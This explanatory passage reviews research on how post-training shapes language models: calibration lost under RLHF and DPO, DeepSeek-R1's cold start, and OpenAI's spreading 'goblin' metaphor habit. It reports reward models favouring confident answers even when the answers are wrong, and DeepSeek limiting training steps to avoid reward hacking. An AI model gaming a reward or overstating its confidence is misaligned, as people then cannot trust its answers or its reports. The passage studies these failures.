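OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that post-training could harm calibration. The base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. The comparison covers SFT and RLHF together, so it does not show which stage caused the decline.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages better by comparing three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this to DPO's loss, which, unlike the loss used in pretraining and SFT, is not lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. The comparison covers only one lineage, and DPO is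 not RL.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced a related problem, overconfidence, to the reward model. They asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering questions. Two models with only supervised training gave a range of scores, while their counterparts after PPO or DPO mostly gave high ones. The researchers then made two copies of each answer, adding a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the answer was bad.

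The next experiment changed the reward and kept the supervised model fixed, which makes it stronger evidence about the cause. Ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but made calibration worse than in the SFT model. In one alternative, Leng and colleagues first trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. In another, they adjusted the reward directly:

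reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score of the answer without its stated confidence, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward of an answer that scores 1 above average and subtracts 0.8 from one that scores 1 below. Both methods gave better calibration than ordinary PPO at similar accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, the retrained reward model cut Llama3-8B's calibration error by 6.44 points.

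The SFT models already used both high and low scores, and the reward determined which ones RL made common. A broad warm-start therefore does not protect calibration if the reward favours confidence regardless of accuracy. In the CalibSFT experiments, by contrast, the reward favoured accurate confidence, and a broader start helped.

Newer models are overconfident too, as were the three open models in the CalibSFT study before the extra training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the tendency in its title. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tries to correct it by using the pretrained model to adjust the post-trained model's confidence, without changing the weights of either.

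Calibration can differ more between model generations than between training stages. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, among exam answers to which each model gave a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right on 93% and GPT-3.5 on 55%. A newer model that is better calibrated than its predecessor may still be worse calibrated than its own base model.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without a cold start

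DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model, but only R1 was fine-tuned on cold-start data before RL. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for both models and the intermediate stages.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IF-Eval (instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
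| R1 after the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after the first RL stage | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after the second SFT stage | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold start made DeepSeek-R1 much better at following instructions than R1-Zero, and the first RL stage hardly changed that. The cold start also left the model far behind R1-Zero on mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. RL then recovered most of the difference on AIME, but the final R1 was 9.3 points behind R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points behind on GPQA Diamond. The warm start may have limited what RL could reach, or the gaps may reflect other differences between the pipelines, since R1 had two more training stages and rewards for helpfulness, safety and consistent language.

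The readability results are hard to interpret for the same reason. DeepSeek thinks that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because it was pretrained mainly on those two languages. The cold-start examples were free of mixing, but DeepSeek also added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language, and accepted slightly lower performance as a result. It still observed mixing in the second RL stage, especially when the prompts covered several languages. The warm-start may have made the reasoning more readable, but it did not remove the model's tendency to switch languages.

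R1's use of "I" in its reasoning is relatively easy to trace to its cold-start examples. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek wrote the cold-start reasoning in the first person because it thought users would find this more engaging, and R1 used "I" more often than R1-Zero. An accuracy check gives the same score whichever pronoun the model uses, so RL was unlikely to undo the change.

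In the second RL stage, DeepSeek found that long training against its preference-based reward models could lead to reward hacking, so it used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The KL penalty was very weak in the first stage and most settings carried over to the second, so the step limit was probably the more important protection. DeepSeek had also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers when training the helpfulness reward model, to avoid the kind of length bias that Stiennon and colleagues had measured.

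The cold-start examples used to warm-start R1 came from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with RL. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's solutions, kept those with correct final answers and readable formatting, and removed repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. This process could remove faults that DeepSeek knew about, but an unnoticed habit that RL had reinforced along with correct answers could have passed through.

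### A habit that returned through the training data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an unnoticed habit of this kind spread in the company's models, which began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

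The main source of the goblin mentions was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks from RL training and found that the reward for this personality scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, and it unintentionally gave creature metaphors high scores.

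The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. This is direct evidence that RL can spread a habit beyond the prompts where it is rewarded. The effect resembles the shared learning in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, but it occurred in a commercial model and involved a habit that no researcher had deliberately introduced.

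OpenAI thinks SFT then reinforced the habit. RL made creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became SFT examples, and training on them made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI's account supports this loop but does not measure how much each part contributed. OpenAI does not say what share of the SFT examples contained the words, and it does not describe a second model trained on the same data without them. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use. In that case, RL alone could have produced some or all of the increase again.

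OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the creature words out of training data. For GPT-5.5, which was already in training, it added an instruction to the prompt used in Codex, its coding tool. Even filtering single words took some judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.
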